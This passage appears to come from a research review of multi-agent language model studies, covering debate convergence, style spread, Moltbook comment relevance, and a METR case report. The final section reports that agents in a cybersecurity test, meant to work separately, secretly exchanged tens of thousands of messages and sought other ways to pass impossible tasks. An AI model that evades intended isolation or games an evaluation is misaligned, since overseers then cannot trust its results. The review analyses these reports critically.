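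The debates became friendlier over time. A judge model scored each message's agreement with the previous one from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up complimenting each other's dedication in nearly the same words every turn.

Ko and Geiping also found that the word entropy of each message fell and that consecutive messages shared more and longer word sequences. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, this overlap reached 0.67 to 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Part of the drop in entropy may be due to messages getting shorter, since a message of 16 words can't have more than 4 bits of word entropy. Late messages from one Claude model were as short as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

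The evidence that each model has its own attractor is mixed. Ko and Geiping compare models' final messages with a score that divides the average squared distance between two models' messages by the first model's own spread. They treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models they scored are above it. But the average squared distance always includes the first model's spread, so the score can't be below 1. Two models whose final messages were spread over exactly the same region would score 2, and four of the eight score less than that. Repeated debates did lead back to similar regions, and models also moved apart when the prompt gave them no side to defend. Kong and colleagues' experiment supports the idea too, since a classifier could usually identify the model from its messages even after hundreds of rounds.

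### How style spreads

When different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. To find out which models had moved, Ko and Geiping measured each model's pull towards its partner, where 0 means it ended where it does in self-play and 1 means it ended where its partner does. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano most (0.67). However, GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner, so its score is weak evidence of how easily other models would influence it. The measure also exaggerates the pull in general, because if a model's last message in self-play happened to be unusual, a more typical message in a mixed pair would tend to count as movement towards the partner.

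Specific habits are easier to interpret. In self-play, about a third of the argumentative content in Claude Haiku's messages was commentary on the conversation itself, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. Claude's partners devoted a larger share to such commentary than they did in their own self-play, by an average of 15 percentage points. In a debate about banning phones in schools, for example, Claude asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised the question and began to analyse the conversation in the same way.

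In a game, researchers could easily mistake this kind of influence for strategy. If one agent adopts another's polite or analytical style before cooperating, the style may have spread because of which models were paired, not because of the payoffs.

### Do the two experiments disagree?

Kong and colleagues conclude that vocabulary grows while meaning narrows. Ko and Geiping conclude almost the reverse, that wording narrows while meaning stays varied. The designs differ in several ways:

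| | Kong and colleagues | Ko and Geiping |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Three, usually the same model | Two, the same model or different ones |
| Starting point | No topic | A set topic, usually with opposing sides |
| Length | 200 to 1,000 rounds | 20 turns |
| Measure of wording | Different words used so far | Entropy of each message and overlap between consecutive ones |
| Measure of meaning | Distance of ten-round blocks from the first block | Similarity of an agent's consecutive messages, and distance from the opening |
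| Result for meaning | Distance levels off | Similarity is flat or falls, and distance keeps rising |

The results for wording are compatible, because an agent can use fewer different words in each message while still occasionally adding a new one to the total.

Conversation length explains much of the difference in the results on meaning. Kong and colleagues' conversations contain about seven messages per round, so their first block has about 70. A debate of 20 turns has at most 40 messages, even if both agents speak in every turn, and would end before Kong and colleagues make their first comparison. Kong and colleagues' agents also drifted early on. In a separate analysis of single messages, the average distance from the first message rose from 0.28 at the second message to 0.46 at the 92nd. Ko and Geiping may have recorded the initial drift, and Kong and colleagues the plateau that follows.

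The size of the pieces matters too, because differences between single messages largely cancel out in a long block. Suppose any two messages in a conversation have a similarity of *c*. The averages of two sets of *n* messages then have a similarity of

*nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

With *c* = 0.4 and *n* = 70, this is 0.98. Embedding a long text has a similar effect, although the result is not exactly an average of its messages' embeddings. Blocks can therefore have almost identical embeddings even when the messages in them vary considerably.

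Ko and Geiping's claim that meaning stays varied is also too general. Flat similarity between consecutive messages shows only that they were no more alike at the end than before, and they could have been alike throughout. When most of the wording carries over from one message to the next, as it did for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, each message can add little new meaning. Growing distance from the topic doesn't show variety either, since debates about uniforms and marijuana can both drift from their subjects and end in the same compliments.

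The starting point probably contributes too, since agents debating zoos have a subject they can drift away from, while agents without a topic may begin close to the model's usual way of talking. The experiments had no language model in common and used different embedding models, and either could explain some of the remaining difference. Applying both sets of measures to the same transcripts would show how much.

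Agreement and repetition can both increase without any payoffs, even between agents with opposing instructions. For studies of games, these results matter more than the dispute about meaning. To attribute an increase to a game, a researcher would have to run the same models with the same story and number of messages but no points, and show that agreement or repetition increases more in the game.

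### What agents write on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where language model agents write posts and comment on them. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) analysed about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from three weeks in January and February 2026. They conclude that the agents produce varied text but rarely respond to each other.

Among 5,000 agents that had each written at least ten comments, the median word entropy, a measure of how varied an agent's wording is, was 8.4 bits. This is equivalent to using about 330 words equally often. Each agent's comments were pooled, so the figure partly reflects how much the agent wrote.

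Their second measure, compression distance, is close to 0 if two comments compressed together take up little more space than one, and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. About two thirds of the agents averaged 0.8 or more between their own comments. Shekkizhar and Earle decided against using this measure to compare comments with posts because it is unreliable for such short texts, and the same objection applies to comparing an agent's comments with each other. It can still identify the 1.7% of agents that posted nearly the same text every time.

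The comments under a post also became less novel as they accumulated. In the 15th comment, 32% of the words had not appeared in earlier comments, and in the 30th only 10%. Shekkizhar and Earle infer that two thirds of the 15th comment repeats what others have said, but a comment can make a new point with words already used, and 54% of the word pairs in the 15th comment were still new. The share of new words also falls as any text gets longer. If a writer followed Heaps' law with K = 4 and β = 0.6 and wrote comments of the typical 22 tokens, about 24% of the words in the 15th comment would be new, and 18% in the 30th. The 30th comments on Moltbook were clearly below that. One reason may be that some agents comment repeatedly, including one that left 1,002 comments under a single post.

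The evidence on relevance is stronger. Shekkizhar and Earle compared each comment with its own post and with ten random posts. In 65% of cases, the comment shared no more vocabulary with its own post than with the random ones. Some of these comments could have discussed the same subject in different words, so the researchers also compared embeddings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no content words with their post, only 29% were noticeably closer to it in meaning than to random posts. About 40% of all comments were therefore unrelated to their post by both measures.

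A judge model classified 28% of a sample of comments as spam, 22% as off-topic and 13% as substantive. Shekkizhar and Earle chose fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative relevance, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole platform. A second judge model gave the same category as the first to only two thirds of the comments it checked.

Only 5% of comments were replies to other comments. These replies were more relevant than the other comments, as only 27% of them shared no content words with the message they answered. Replying directly may encourage an agent to engage with the message, or more capable agents may be more likely to use the reply function.

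Observation on this scale covers agents that many people set up for their own purposes, whereas laboratory experiments usually test a few models with one prompt. It also shows that variety is a poor measure of interaction, because an agent can write something different under every post without taking any of the posts into account.

The causes are much harder to establish. Shekkizhar and Earle did not know which models or prompts the agents used. They also could not replace a post and see whether the comment changed, as Lorè and colleagues did with messages in games. An agent that advertises a product may be following its owner's instructions, and a simple script may produce the same comment as a language model with a poor prompt. The platform also has no shared task, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the others.

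### Agents that gave up their own chances

Agents sometimes behave as if they were playing a game even when nobody has designed one. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to obtain information for the group.

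The situation resembles the Volunteer's Dilemma, but volunteers may have sacrificed little. METR notes that some of these agents believed their own result was already spoiled, and an agent with no chance of success loses nothing by helping the others. Many had also been given impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in finding another way to pass.

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent that questioned whether an experiment was worth its remaining running time, but went ahead after others repeatedly urged it to. The sociologist Or Rubin, of Tel Aviv University, offers three possible explanations. The agent may have given in because models learn to be agreeable, it may have followed examples of self-sacrifice in human writing, or its training may have rewarded success as a group. All three would produce the same behaviour in this case.

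These are case reports, without a control group or a known payoff for each agent. There was too much text for people to read, so METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A game could test the explanations by varying an agent's own chance of success and whether the others can send it messages. If agents volunteered only when their own chances were close to zero, they would be giving up almost nothing. If agents with good chances volunteered only after others had urged them to, persuasion would be the more likely cause.
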